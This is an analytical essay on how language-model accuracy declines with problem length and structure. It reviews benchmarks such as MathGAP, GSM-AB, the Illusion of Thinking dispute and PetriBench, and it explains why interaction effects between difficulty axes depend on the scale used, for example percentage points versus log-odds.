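Opedal and colleagues used MathGAP to vary both the length and the shape of solutions, generating 400 problems for each test set. In linear problems, each result feeds straight into the next step. On linear problems with depths of 6 to 10, most models' accuracy fell moderately as depth increased, and Llama 3 70B solved nearly all the problems.

Most models did worse on wide problems, which ask for the total of 7 to 11 quantities. The team found this somewhat surprising because these problems have only one proof step. But adding 11 numbers takes 10 additions, so a count of proof steps understates the work.

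The hardest problems were nonlinear, meaning that the solver has to work out intermediate results separately before combining them. In a short example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has ten more than her. John has 11 apples, Emily has 19, and Lucy's lead over Sam equals Emily's lead over John. The solver works out Lucy's total of 27 and Emily's lead of 8 separately, then subtracts to get Sam's 19. As the depth of such problems rose from 3 to 6, the accuracy of every model, including GPT-4o, fell towards zero.

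Length alone doesn't explain this result, because accuracy was considerably lower in most cases on nonlinear problems of depth 3 than on linear problems of depth 9, though both state ten facts. Opedal and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retrieving results they derived much earlier, and that comparisons of two differences are rare in training data. They found both retrieval and comparison errors in the models' answers. The limit of 4,096 tokens for prompt and answer may also have affected results on the longest problems.

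Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, did better on the nonlinear problems. Even so, the team built a set of problems of which o1-preview solved only 5% and DeepSeek-R1 only 11%.

### Nine axes varied one at a time

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, extended this approach to nine structural axes of algebra problems with no story. The axes include nesting depth, the length of a chain of dependent steps, the size of the numbers and the number of parallel results. A program generates the problems, changing one axis at a time and keeping the others at their minimum. The team tested seven models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B.

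Patil and colleagues' main finding comes from problems that require a model to hold many intermediate results in parallel. Each problem is a sum of single-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4, with between 2 and 200 products. All seven models scored 100% with up to 12 products and 0% with 30 or more. Patil and colleagues conclude that the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, has a fixed limit on how many intermediate results it can hold, and that adding parameters doesn't raise it.

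A constant error rate can't produce such a fall. A problem with 30 products takes 59 operations, counting the additions. For accuracy on these problems to be as low as 5%, p would have to be about 0.95, and the models would then have solved only 31% of the problems with 12 products. Something must have changed between 12 and 30 products, but an architectural limit is only one of several possible explanations.

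An output limit is one possible explanation. The prompt required step-by-step working, which can take several hundred tokens for 30 products and 29 additions. The paper doesn't give a maximum response length, but a low one would cut off models of every size at about the same point, as observed.

The scoring makes the zeros even stranger, because an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.5% of the right value. Thirty products of single digits typically add up to several hundred, so a total that is off by two or three would often pass, and models that made an occasional slip should have earned some points.

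A solver can also add each product to a running total and remember only that total, instead of holding 30 results at once. On a similar task, Qwen3 235B solved more than 40% of plain sums with about 100 terms.

Other results in the study look odd for the same reason. GPT-4o mini solved every chain of up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. Yet it scored 72% on the GSM-Symbolic problems with two added clauses, and the phone-call example from that set takes about nine operations. A complete failure at five steps of simple arithmetic is therefore more likely to come from the test setup than the model.

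The number of problems is also uncertain. The paper describes 50 problems per level, but it reports scores of 17%, 25% and 67%, which are impossible with 50. Those scores fit four to six problems per level, and another passage mentions 50 problems per axis. With six problems, a score of 100% is compatible with a true accuracy of 61%, and a score of 0% with 39%. The fall in accuracy is real, since all seven models show it, but there are too few problems to show that a small and a large model fail at the same point.

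None of the seven was a frontier reasoning model, so the study can't establish a general limit for transformers. Rerunning the parallel sums with such a model, a generous output limit and the full 50 problems per level would test for one directly. Until then, the results are better evidence that these models failed under these conditions than of a general limit.

### State tracking over 50 steps

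*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the pⁿ formula directly. It gave five models three kinds of task at ten lengths from 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials at each length. In the grid task, the model applies rotations and shifts to a 3×3 grid. In the pointer task, it updates seven variables that hold digits. In the social task, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and the model must work out every relationship that follows from each new one.

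The team fitted one value of p to each combination of model and task. The table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's observed accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its fitted values of p, 0.987 for pointers and 0.929 for the grid.

| Steps | Pointers: observed | Pointers: predicted | Grid: observed | Grid: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 58% | 69% |
| 10 | 90% | 88% | 25% | 48% |
| 25 | 80% | 72% | 20% | 16% |
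| 50 | 55% | 52% | 10% | 2.5% |

The formula describes the pointer task well. On the grid, accuracy at first falls faster than the formula predicts, then levels off. A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce this shape, and so would errors that cancel out. In 21% of Claude's correct answers on the grid, at least one intermediate step was wrong.

Chapra and colleagues call pⁿ an optimistic estimate because, they argue, one error makes further errors more likely. This reasoning is doubtful because they define p as the chance of getting a step right when the state before it is correct. After the first error, the chain has already failed, so later errors can't lower the predicted accuracy. The observed accuracy at 50 steps was higher than predicted on both tasks.

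On the social task, Claude solved 35% of problems with five updates and 5% of those with ten, and the other models did worse. The team attributes this drop to the architecture. But each step in this task is much larger than a step in the others. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a new alliance can change many of them. If the model had to check every pair after each update, even a 99.7% success rate per pair would produce the fitted value of 0.863 per update.

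Prompt formatting also affected accuracy. At 15 updates, Claude solved none of 20 problems with the standard prompt, and none when it had to restate all relationships after every update. When the team added markers for each agent's position, it solved 20%. Changing the prompt doesn't alter the architecture, so at least part of the failure had another cause. The study included no reasoning models, and the team considers testing them the most informative next experiment.

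### Tedious tasks for reasoning models

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests models, including reasoning models, on tasks designed to become more tedious without requiring a new idea, such as counting words in a longer text or planning a trip through more cities. In one task, the model gets a logical formula and must choose which of four sets of values makes it true, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 16 variables, o1 was right 100% of the time at a nesting depth of 4, 73% at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12.

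These formulas can roughly double in size with each level of depth, so depth 12 may involve hundreds of times as many operations as depth 4. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply over this range even if the error rate per operation is very low.

On word counting, o1 scored 95% or above for texts of a few hundred words, but below 40% when it had to count three or more words in texts of at least 2,000 words. On travel planning problems with 20 cities on the map and eight to visit, o1 solved 75% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 5%. Both tasks count a problem as solved if any of five attempts is correct, so the scores overstate how reliably the models succeed on a single attempt. A model with a 45% chance of success per attempt would score 95%.

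Malek and colleagues list the accumulation of small errors as one of several causes. Models also guessed when a calculation became long, lost track when keeping several counts at once, and made copying mistakes. In a related task at depth 12, replacing single-letter names in formulas with random 20-character strings lowered o1's accuracy from 75% to 62%. The number of logical steps was the same, so the steps themselves had become less reliable.

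The same study shows that shorter problems are not always easier. The team made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. One classic puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all can end up the same colour. They can't in the original, but with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13 they can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair up and all turn maroon.

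Every model did worse on the easy versions. Accuracy fell from 87% to 60% for o1 and from 88% to 74% for the newer o3. On a subset of 64 puzzles, rewriting the easy versions with a different story improved every model's accuracy, raising o1's from 50% to 59%. Some of the errors were therefore caused by resemblance to a famous puzzle, and step counts can't predict such errors.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

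The best-known claim about long reasoning chains comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a simulator can check move by move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

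Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to near zero in every model tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Near the collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable problem-solving skills for planning.

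A reply followed within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Malek and colleagues say the reply first appeared as a joke but consider some of its objections legitimate. It makes three main points:

- A complete list of moves for a large tower exceeds the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks.
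- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong on impossible problems.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in most cases. He ran only a few trials.

The point about impossible problems was correct. In a revised version, the Apple team dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks.

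The output limit explains much less. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before models reached it, and suggests that they stop early to save space. A model that did this would leave a correct but incomplete list. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, but the Apple team reports that the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

The Tower of Hanoi program is weak evidence of planning, since solutions to the puzzle are common in textbooks and online. But it does show that a model can write out the correct method and still fail to carry it out. The recursive function is only a few lines long, but executing it for 15 disks takes 32,767 correct moves in a row.

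A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move, five-disk puzzle nearly every time. Even a 95% success rate on that puzzle implies that p is above 0.998. At that rate, the model should solve 66% of eight-disk puzzles and make a mistake in the first 40 moves only about 6% of the time. Its first error also came sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100). Each move apparently becomes less reliable as the number of disks grows. The data don't show why, but the solver has more disks to track, and a model that writes less reasoning may be checking less.

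Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials per setting. To remove the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so response length can't be the only cause of failure. Errors can still accumulate across short stages, since all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle must be right and the model has to work out from each new position where it is in the solution. A version in which two copies of the model took turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

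The results for River Crossing were very different. On solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across the river with a boat for four, a task that can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with a boat for two. The Apple team had defended its River Crossing result by pointing out that most models already failed at three pairs with a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. That failure was therefore specific to the models the team tested.

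The two puzzles show that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Two hundred repetitive moves can be easier than a much shorter sequence in which each choice restricts the next. The evidence for a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is stronger, because it held up after both the revision and the test with short stages. But it comes from models from the first half of 2025 that had to write out every move without tools, so it can't establish a permanent limit on reasoning models.

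## How to measure difficulty raised on two axes at once

Patil and colleagues varied the nine axes of their algebra problems only one at a time. Such a test shows how a model handles long numbers in a short problem, or many operations on short numbers. None of its problems combine long numbers with many operations, so it can't show whether the two together reduce performance more than their separate effects suggest.

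### Why testing one axis at a time is not enough

Two axes with two levels each give four cells. A tester who raises one axis at a time tests only three of them: the easy cell, the cell with more operations and the cell with longer numbers. Suppose a model scores 99%, 90% and 90% on these. Its accuracy on problems with both more operations and longer numbers could be 80% or 10%, and testing more problems in the first three cells would not narrow the range. The tester has to test the fourth cell or assume a rule for combining the two effects.

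A grid, or factorial design, puts problems in every cell and uses them more efficiently. With 100 problems in each of four cells, comparing few operations with many uses 200 problems on each side, as does comparing short numbers with long ones. Spreading the same 400 problems over three cells would leave about 133 on each side.

Medical researchers use factorial trials to test two treatments at once. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, cite a review of 44 such trials, of which 82% used the design mainly for efficiency and 18% mainly to study joint effects. They warn that these trials are often too small to detect joint effects. A joint effect is a difference between two differences, and if all cells are equally noisy, its standard error is twice that of the average effect of one treatment.

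The drawback of a grid is its size. Seven axes give 128 cells with two levels each and 78,125 with five, so most grids for language models cross only two or three axes.

### The GSM-AB grid

Yu-Bin Liu and Shi-Ju Ran built GSM-AB, a grid of 20 cells with 100 problems each, for *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (November 2026).

A program first drew expressions with six-digit numbers, using addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a language model wrote a word problem around each one. For the five-, four- and three-digit versions, the program kept the operators, the brackets and the shape of the expression tree, and drew new numbers.

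Liu and Ran controlled the wording less tightly. The language model wrote a new text for every number length, using everyday settings for small numbers and others, such as warehouse inventories or website traffic, for six-digit ones. Problems with two operations describe short, direct situations, while those with five or six have separate branches that come together at the end. A stronger model wrote most of the newer problems with four or more operations. A drop in accuracy as the number of operations increases may therefore partly reflect a change in style.

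Every problem also had to pass a check in which a language model answered it correctly. At six operations, only 95 of 196 new candidates passed. The check removes faulty problems, but it can also remove sound ones that are hard for models, which would make the hardest cells somewhat too easy. For problems with four or more operations, the checking model was usually DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is related to one of the tested models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

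The two axes are not fully independent, because the digit count covers only the numbers in the problem text, and intermediate results can be longer. The product of two six-digit numbers has 11 or 12 digits, and a problem with six operations has more chances to use such a product in a later step. The longest intermediate results therefore tend to occur in problems with both high digit counts and many operations.

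Liu and Ran tested two large models on the whole grid with one worked example and internal thinking disabled. The models solved each problem once in ordinary language and once as executable code, and accuracy was much higher with code. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly in ordinary language.

| Digits | 2 operations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
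| 3 | 99 | 97 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| 4 | 95 | 92 | 91 | 80 | 82 |
| 5 | 84 | 71 | 56 | 42 | 31 |
| 6 | 73 | 58 | 51 | 27 | 21 |

To summarize the grid, Liu and Ran average the accuracies over one axis and fit a straight line along the other. By this measure, Qwen loses 16.7 points per added digit. The average hides the joint effect, since the same fit gives a loss of 8.9 points per digit for problems with two operations and 24.9 for problems with six. Liu and Ran warn that such slopes depend on how close the scores are to 0% or 100%, and they report no margins of error.

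### Predicting the hardest cell

The four corners of the table form a two-by-two grid. Qwen solves 99% of the problems in the easiest cell, 87% when only the number of operations increases, 73% when only the numbers get longer, and 21% when both increase. The predictions that follow are calculated from these published percentages and do not appear in Liu and Ran's paper.

More operations cost 12 points and longer numbers cost 26. Subtracting both from 99% leaves 61%, which is 40 points above the real result. Another way is to multiply the proportions that survive each change:

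0.99 × (0.87 / 0.99) × (0.73 / 0.99) = 0.64

This rule would be right if longer numbers and additional operations caused failures independently. It predicts 64%, which is even further off.

Both rules may be unsuitable, although by either one something about the combination appears to break the model. Longer numbers make each operation harder, and a longer problem repeats the harder operation more often. If each operation has a fixed chance of success that depends only on the length of the numbers, tripling the operations from two to six cubes the accuracy. At six digits, accuracy would fall from 73% to 0.73³ = 39% without any weakness specific to the combination.

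The cube rule only partly explains the results. At three digits it predicts 0.99³ = 97%, but Qwen scored 87%. Longer problems evidently add difficulties that a fixed error rate doesn't account for, such as larger intermediate results or more complicated wording. Even so, the rule more than halves the gap between prediction and result in the hardest cell.

Measured by the number of digits in the text, the workload also grows by more than the sum of the two separate increases. The easiest problems contain three three-digit numbers, or 9 digits in all. Raising only the number of operations gives seven three-digit numbers, or 21 digits, and raising only the length of the numbers gives three six-digit numbers, or 18 digits. Adding both increases to the original 9 would give 30 digits, but a problem with seven six-digit numbers has 42.

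### Interaction depends on the scale

Two axes interact when their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict on a stated scale. Let a₀₀ be the accuracy with both axes at their easiest level, a₁₀ and a₀₁ the accuracies with one axis raised, and a₁₁ the accuracy with both raised. Walter and Belo define interaction on three scales. The last uses odds, the ratio of correct to wrong answers, a/(1 − a).

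| Scale | Interaction | Value if there is none | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | a₁₁ − a₁₀ − a₀₁ + a₀₀ | 0 | −40 points |
| Ratio of accuracies | a₁₁a₀₀ / (a₁₀a₀₁) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Odds ratio | the same with odds in place of accuracies | 1 | 1.45 |

When difficulty is raised on both axes, Qwen does much worse than its separate drops predict if they are measured in percentage points or ratios, but slightly better than predicted if they are measured on the odds scale.

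Walter and Belo point out that the absence of interaction on one scale implies interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* similarly states that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Saying that two difficulties "interact" is therefore not very informative unless the tester names the scale.

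Psychologists face the same problem. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative memory experiment in which a longer delay lowers recall by 30 points after weak learning and by 16 points after strong learning. Delay and learning interact in their effects on recall, but their effects on the strength of the memory may still be additive if equal losses of strength don't produce equal losses in recall. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports this pattern in real data. Repeating a statement makes people more likely to judge it true, and the increase is usually largest for ambiguous statements, but a constant shift on an underlying scale can account for the difference.

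If raising difficulty on either axis always lowers accuracy, some rescaling of accuracy will remove the interaction in a two-by-two grid. Qwen's accuracies at the four corners are 99%, 87%, 73% and 21%, and a tester could stretch or compress the intervals between them until the two effects are additive. The interaction would remain on every scale only if an effect reversed, for example if longer numbers hurt accuracy at two operations but improved it at six. A tester should therefore have a reason for choosing a scale, and preferably choose it before seeing the results. A larger grid gives a stricter test because a single scale has to fit all the cells.

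### The log-odds model

One reason to use log-odds is that accuracy can't go below zero or above 100%, while log-odds have no limits. Another is long use in testing. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the Rasch model, published in 1960 and now applied to language models, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the ability of the test-taker minus the difficulty of the question. For a grid, the difficulty can have two parts:

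logit(a) = ln( a / (1 − a) ) = θ − b₁x₁ − b₂x₂

Here θ is the model's log-odds in the easiest cell. The variable x₁ is 1 for problems with six operations and 0 for those with two, and x₂ is 1 for six-digit numbers and 0 for three-digit ones. The penalties b₁ and b₂ measure how much each change lowers the log-odds. The formula has no term for the combination, so it assumes the two changes do not interact on the log-odds scale.

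Three of Qwen's corners determine the three unknowns:

- In the easiest cell, 99% gives θ = ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.595.
- With more operations, 87% gives log-odds of 1.901, so b₁ = 4.595 − 1.901 = 2.694.
- With longer numbers, 73% gives log-odds of 0.995, so b₂ = 4.595 − 0.995 = 3.600.

The prediction for the hardest cell is 4.595 − 2.694 − 3.600 = −1.699, which converts to an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^1.699), or about 15%. Qwen scored 21%. On the log-odds scale, two separate penalties are enough to produce the collapse without any special interaction.

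The penalties apply to one model and may not apply to another. Qwen scored 82% on problems with four digits and six operations, against 75% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At six digits and six operations, Qwen scored 21% and DeepSeek 76%. A Rasch model with one difficulty per question can't produce this reversal, because it ranks the language models in the same order on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* adds a term to the Rasch model for questions that favour particular language models.

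### Why accuracy near the ceiling conceals a large penalty

In the easiest cell, Qwen gives 99 correct answers for each wrong one. With more operations it gives about 6.7, so the additional operations divide the odds of a correct answer by 14.8, even though accuracy drops only from 99% to 87%.

With six-digit numbers, Qwen starts at 2.7 correct answers for each wrong one. Dividing these odds by the same 14.8 leaves 0.18, or roughly one correct answer for every five or six wrong ones. Accuracy drops 58 points, from 73% to 15%, whereas the same penalty lowers it by 12 points in the other row of the grid.

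A small change in log-odds changes accuracy by a × (1 − a) times as much, where a is the current accuracy. This factor is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.01 at 99%, so the same small log-odds penalty removes about 25 times as many points at 50% as at 99%. A model with accuracy near 100% can therefore take one large penalty with little loss, and a second penalty of similar size then moves it through the range where accuracy falls fastest.

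A saturated benchmark measures models in the range where accuracy changes least with ability. Two models with true accuracies of 99% and 99.9% are less than one point apart, but their odds of answering correctly differ by a factor of ten. If raising difficulty on both axes reduces both models' odds by the same factor, and the weaker model falls to 15%, the stronger one still scores about 65%.

### The same calculation on other grids

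DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a milder version of Qwen's pattern. It scored 99% in the easiest cell of GSM-AB, 97% with more operations, 95% with longer numbers, and 76% with both. The log-odds model predicts about 86% with both, ten points too high.

A grid from another study uses arithmetic without a story. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, mainly investigate whether a model can still learn from problems it already solves every time. To sort their problems by difficulty, they tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on chain sums such as 381 − 706 − 602 + 383, varying the number of terms and the number of digits. With three terms of three digits each, accuracy was 93%. It fell to 82% when one axis was raised to six, 76% when the other was, and 56% when both were. The published table's labels don't make clear which axis is which, but the calculation gives about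 52% for raising both either way.

Hiss and colleagues also extended both axes from six to ten. The table compares four rules' predictions for the hardest cell, calculated from the published percentages. Aktepe and Heck use the probit scale, which resembles log-odds but takes its curve from the normal distribution.

| Grid | Easiest cell, one axis raised, other axis raised | Adding drops | Multiplying ratios | Log-odds | Probit | Observed |
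|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, GSM-AB | 99, 87, 73 | 61 | 64 | 15 | 28 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GSM-AB | 99, 97, 95 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 88 | 76 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, chain sums from 3 to 6 | 93, 82, 76 | 65 | 67 | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, chain sums from 6 to 10 | 56, 27, 28 | −1 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

In the last row, adding the separate drops predicts an accuracy below zero. The interaction in percentage points also changes sign there, because accuracy has little room left to fall and the model does better on the combination than the sum predicts. In percentage points, the same model on the same kind of task seems fragile in one half of the grid and resilient in the other. On the log-odds scale, the prediction is within four points in both halves.

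The chain sums improve on GSM-AB because they have no wording that could change with the difficulty and because there are many more of them. The cell with six terms and six digits has 2,955 problems, with eight attempts at each. Hiss and colleagues checked whether other properties, such as the share of additions or the largest intermediate value, affected accuracy within that cell. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 63% in every subgroup, so the two axes account for most of what makes these sums hard.

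These grids don't show whether log-odds or probit is the better scale. The two predictions for Qwen3.5-27B lie on either side of the observed 21%, and both predictions for DeepSeek are too high. Either scale does much better than adding drops or multiplying ratios, which miss by 40 points or more in the most extreme case.

A larger study of reading tasks also found that an additive log-odds model works well as a first approximation. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, fitted one to the results of four language models on 6,550 questions about long documents. They sorted the questions into nine cells by how much of the document the answer depends on and how widely that evidence is scattered. The additive model came within one point of the observed score in eight of the nine cells.

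Qin and colleagues also found interactions that remain on the log-odds scale. Scores fell more with document length when the evidence was widely scattered. The difference was statistically significant but small. For a typical increase in length, scores fell by 2.0 points with scattered evidence and 1.1 points with concentrated evidence. They analysed existing questions and did not vary one property while holding the others fixed, so the associations may have other causes.

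### How much depends on one wrong answer

The calculation for Qwen has a weak point because its 99% in the easiest cell means one wrong answer in 100, and the value of θ depends on that answer.

The usual margin of error is unreliable here. It is zero for a perfect score, and for Qwen it gives 99% plus or minus two points, a range that extends above 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% will make no errors on a set of 100 problems 37% of the time, so the usual 95% interval will contain the true value only about 63% of the time.

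The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, contains it in about 92%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the usual interval least reliable for small samples and high accuracies. It describes the Wilson interval and two others, including the more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval, as reasonable choices.

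For 99 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. The next table shows how the log-odds prediction changes over that range if the other two corners stay as measured.

| True accuracy in the easiest cell | Prediction for Qwen (observed: 21%) | Prediction for DeepSeek (observed: 76%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 97% |
| 97% | 36% | 95% |
| 98% | 27% | 93% |
| 99% | 15% | 86% |
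| 99.5% | 8% | 76% |
| 99.8% | 3% | 55% |

If Qwen's true accuracy in the easiest cell were 95%, its 21% in the hardest cell would be far below the predicted 49%, a strong interaction even on the log-odds scale. If it were 99.8%, the 21% would be far above the prediction. The prediction would match the observed result if true accuracy in the easiest cell were about 98.6% for Qwen and 99.5% for DeepSeek, both within half a point of the measured 99%.

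Sampling error in the other cells adds to the uncertainty. If the four cells are treated as independent, the approximate combined 95% interval for Qwen's interaction runs from −54 to −26 in percentage points, and from about 0.2 to 13 as an odds ratio. Qwen's accuracy on the combination is therefore clearly lower than adding the drops would suggest, but the log-odds model could be predicting either too much or too little. The easiest cell contributes over 80% of the variance on the log-odds scale. DeepSeek's odds-ratio interval is also wide, from 0.04 to about 6.

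Starting from a neighbouring cell with more errors gives a rough check on the result for Qwen. The table shows predictions from four starting points for the same hardest cell, where the observed figure is 21%.

| Starting cell | Accuracy there | More operations only | Longer numbers only | Adding drops | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 digits, 2 operations | 99 | 87 | 73 | 61 | 15 |
| 3 digits, 3 operations | 97 | 87 | 58 | 48 | 22 |
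| 4 digits, 2 operations | 95 | 82 | 73 | 60 | 39 |
| 4 digits, 3 operations | 92 | 82 | 58 | 48 | 35 |

The log-odds predictions range from 15% to 39%. With four-digit starting points, Qwen does worse on the combination than predicted, although the gap is within 1.5 standard errors, so some interaction may exist on the log-odds scale too. It would be much smaller than the gap in percentage points suggests, since adding the drops overestimates the combined drop by at least 27 points from every starting cell.

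DeepSeek's result is similarly sensitive to a single cell. At three digits, it scored 92% with five operations and 97% with six, an unlikely improvement that probably reflects chance or the wording. If it had also scored 92% with six operations, the log-odds prediction would be 69% instead of 86%, and DeepSeek's 76% would be better than predicted.

A faulty problem could have the same effect as a lucky or unlucky answer. Both models made one error in the easiest cell. If the missed problem is ambiguous, the true count could be 99 correct answers out of 99, which makes the log-odds infinite. A common remedy is to add half a correct and half a wrong answer to the count, which gives odds of 199 to 1 and lowers the prediction for Qwen to 8%. It would be better to read the missed problem and check whether it is ambiguous.

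### How many problems each cell needs

The precision of a log-odds estimate depends mainly on the number of errors when accuracy is high, and on the number of correct answers when it is low. The standard error is approximately

SE = 1 / √( n × a × (1 − a) )

where n is the number of problems in the cell. A tester who wants to know the log-odds to within 0.5 either way, with 95% confidence, needs about 15 for the product under the root. At an accuracy of 73%, 78 problems are enough. At 87% it takes 136, and at 99% about 1,550.

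GSM-AB has the same number of problems in every cell, which is convenient for computing averages but poor for estimating interactions. Splitting the 400 problems in the four corner cells into about 230 in the easiest cell and 50 to 70 in each of the others would reduce the standard error of Qwen's interaction from 1.10 to 0.89 in log-odds. Reducing it to about 0.5 would require about 1,260 problems, but most would be in the easiest cell, where problems take little work to generate and check.

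A tester can also begin the grid at a harder level, where the model already makes some errors. This gives a more precise estimate of the interaction from fewer problems, but it leaves out the cells that resemble a saturated benchmark, so it can't show how much a near-perfect score on those cells implies about harder problems. Cells can also be too hard, because a score of zero can't fall any further. At six digits, the small Qwen3-0.6B solved none of the problems written in ordinary language with five or six operations, so its results there can't show any additional loss from the sixth operation.

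### What a grid report should contain

Readers can redo the calculations above only because Liu and Ran printed all 20 cells. The averages and slopes alone would not have shown that the loss per digit nearly triples between two and six operations. A report on a grid should therefore give the number of correct answers and the number of problems in every cell, with a confidence interval that is reliable near 100% accuracy, such as the Wilson interval.

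A report should name the scale for any claim about interaction and print the predicted accuracy next to the observed accuracy. Percentage points are better for a user who wants to know how many more answers will be wrong, while log-odds are better for a researcher who wants to know whether the combination is harder than the separate effects would predict. Reporting both would prevent much confusion, since Qwen's results show a large interaction on one scale and no clear one on the other.

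Results for individual problems allow a better analysis than cell totals. In GSM-AB, each arithmetic structure appears at all four number lengths, so a regression can give every structure its own baseline difficulty, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* does for rewritten problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models for benchmarks in general, partly because they estimate each question's difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency that published it, adds that evaluators often don't say whether their accuracy figure describes only the test questions or the wider set they represent. For a grid, the margin of error should cover the wider set, because the purpose is to learn about all six-digit problems with six operations, not just the 100 in the test.

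Finally, the tester should report how they made and filtered the problems, including the share rejected in each cell. If half the candidates in the hardest cell failed a check by another language model, the accuracy in that cell describes only problems that such a model can solve. The tester should also report the prompt, the reasoning setting and the limit on response length, since these can affect the results too. A short limit can cut off the longest solutions, which are most common where both axes are high, and the result would look like an interaction on any scale.

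## Joint failures in recent models

Liu and Ran tested their two large models on GSM-AB with internal thinking disabled. Models that reason at length before answering do better, but they too can score almost perfectly on easy problems and fail on problems that are harder in several ways at once.

Reports of such failures often mix three claims that need different evidence. An easy and a hard test are enough to show that accuracy falls on harder problems. Showing that models rank differently on hard problems requires testing several models. Showing that two axes interact requires a full grid and a prediction, such as the one from the log-odds model, for the cells where both axes are high.

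### Questions about Petri nets

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Petri nets, which engineers use to describe systems where several processes run at once, such as communication protocols and production lines. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions. When a transition fires, it consumes tokens from its input places and produces tokens in its output places. It can fire only if its input places hold enough tokens.

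Suppose place A holds two tokens and place B none. Transition *t* takes one token from A and puts two into B. The net starts at (2, 0), moves to (1, 2) and then to (0, 4), where it stops. If we add a transition *u* that takes one token from B and puts one into A, firing *t* and then *u* takes the net from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The net can repeat this cycle forever, adding a token to B each time. The table shows the benchmark's six tasks applied to both nets.

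| Task | Question | With *t* only | With *t* and *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinimumTokenSteps | What is the smallest number of firings after which B holds at least four tokens? | 2 | 2 |
| ReachableMarkings | How many different states can occur within three firings, counting the first? | 3 | 6 |
| L0 liveness | Is *t* dead, meaning that it can never fire? | No | No |
| L4 liveness | Can *t* always fire again at some later point? | No | Yes |
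| Deadlock | Can the net reach a state where nothing can fire? | Yes | No |
| Boundedness | Is there a limit to the number of tokens in every place? | Yes | No |

Adding one transition changes four of the six answers. The nets in the benchmark are much larger. An average Deadlock net has 34 places and 85 arcs (connections between places and transitions) at the easiest level, and 147 places and 413 arcs at the hardest. The models get the net as a text list, with all the rules explained, and must answer without tools.

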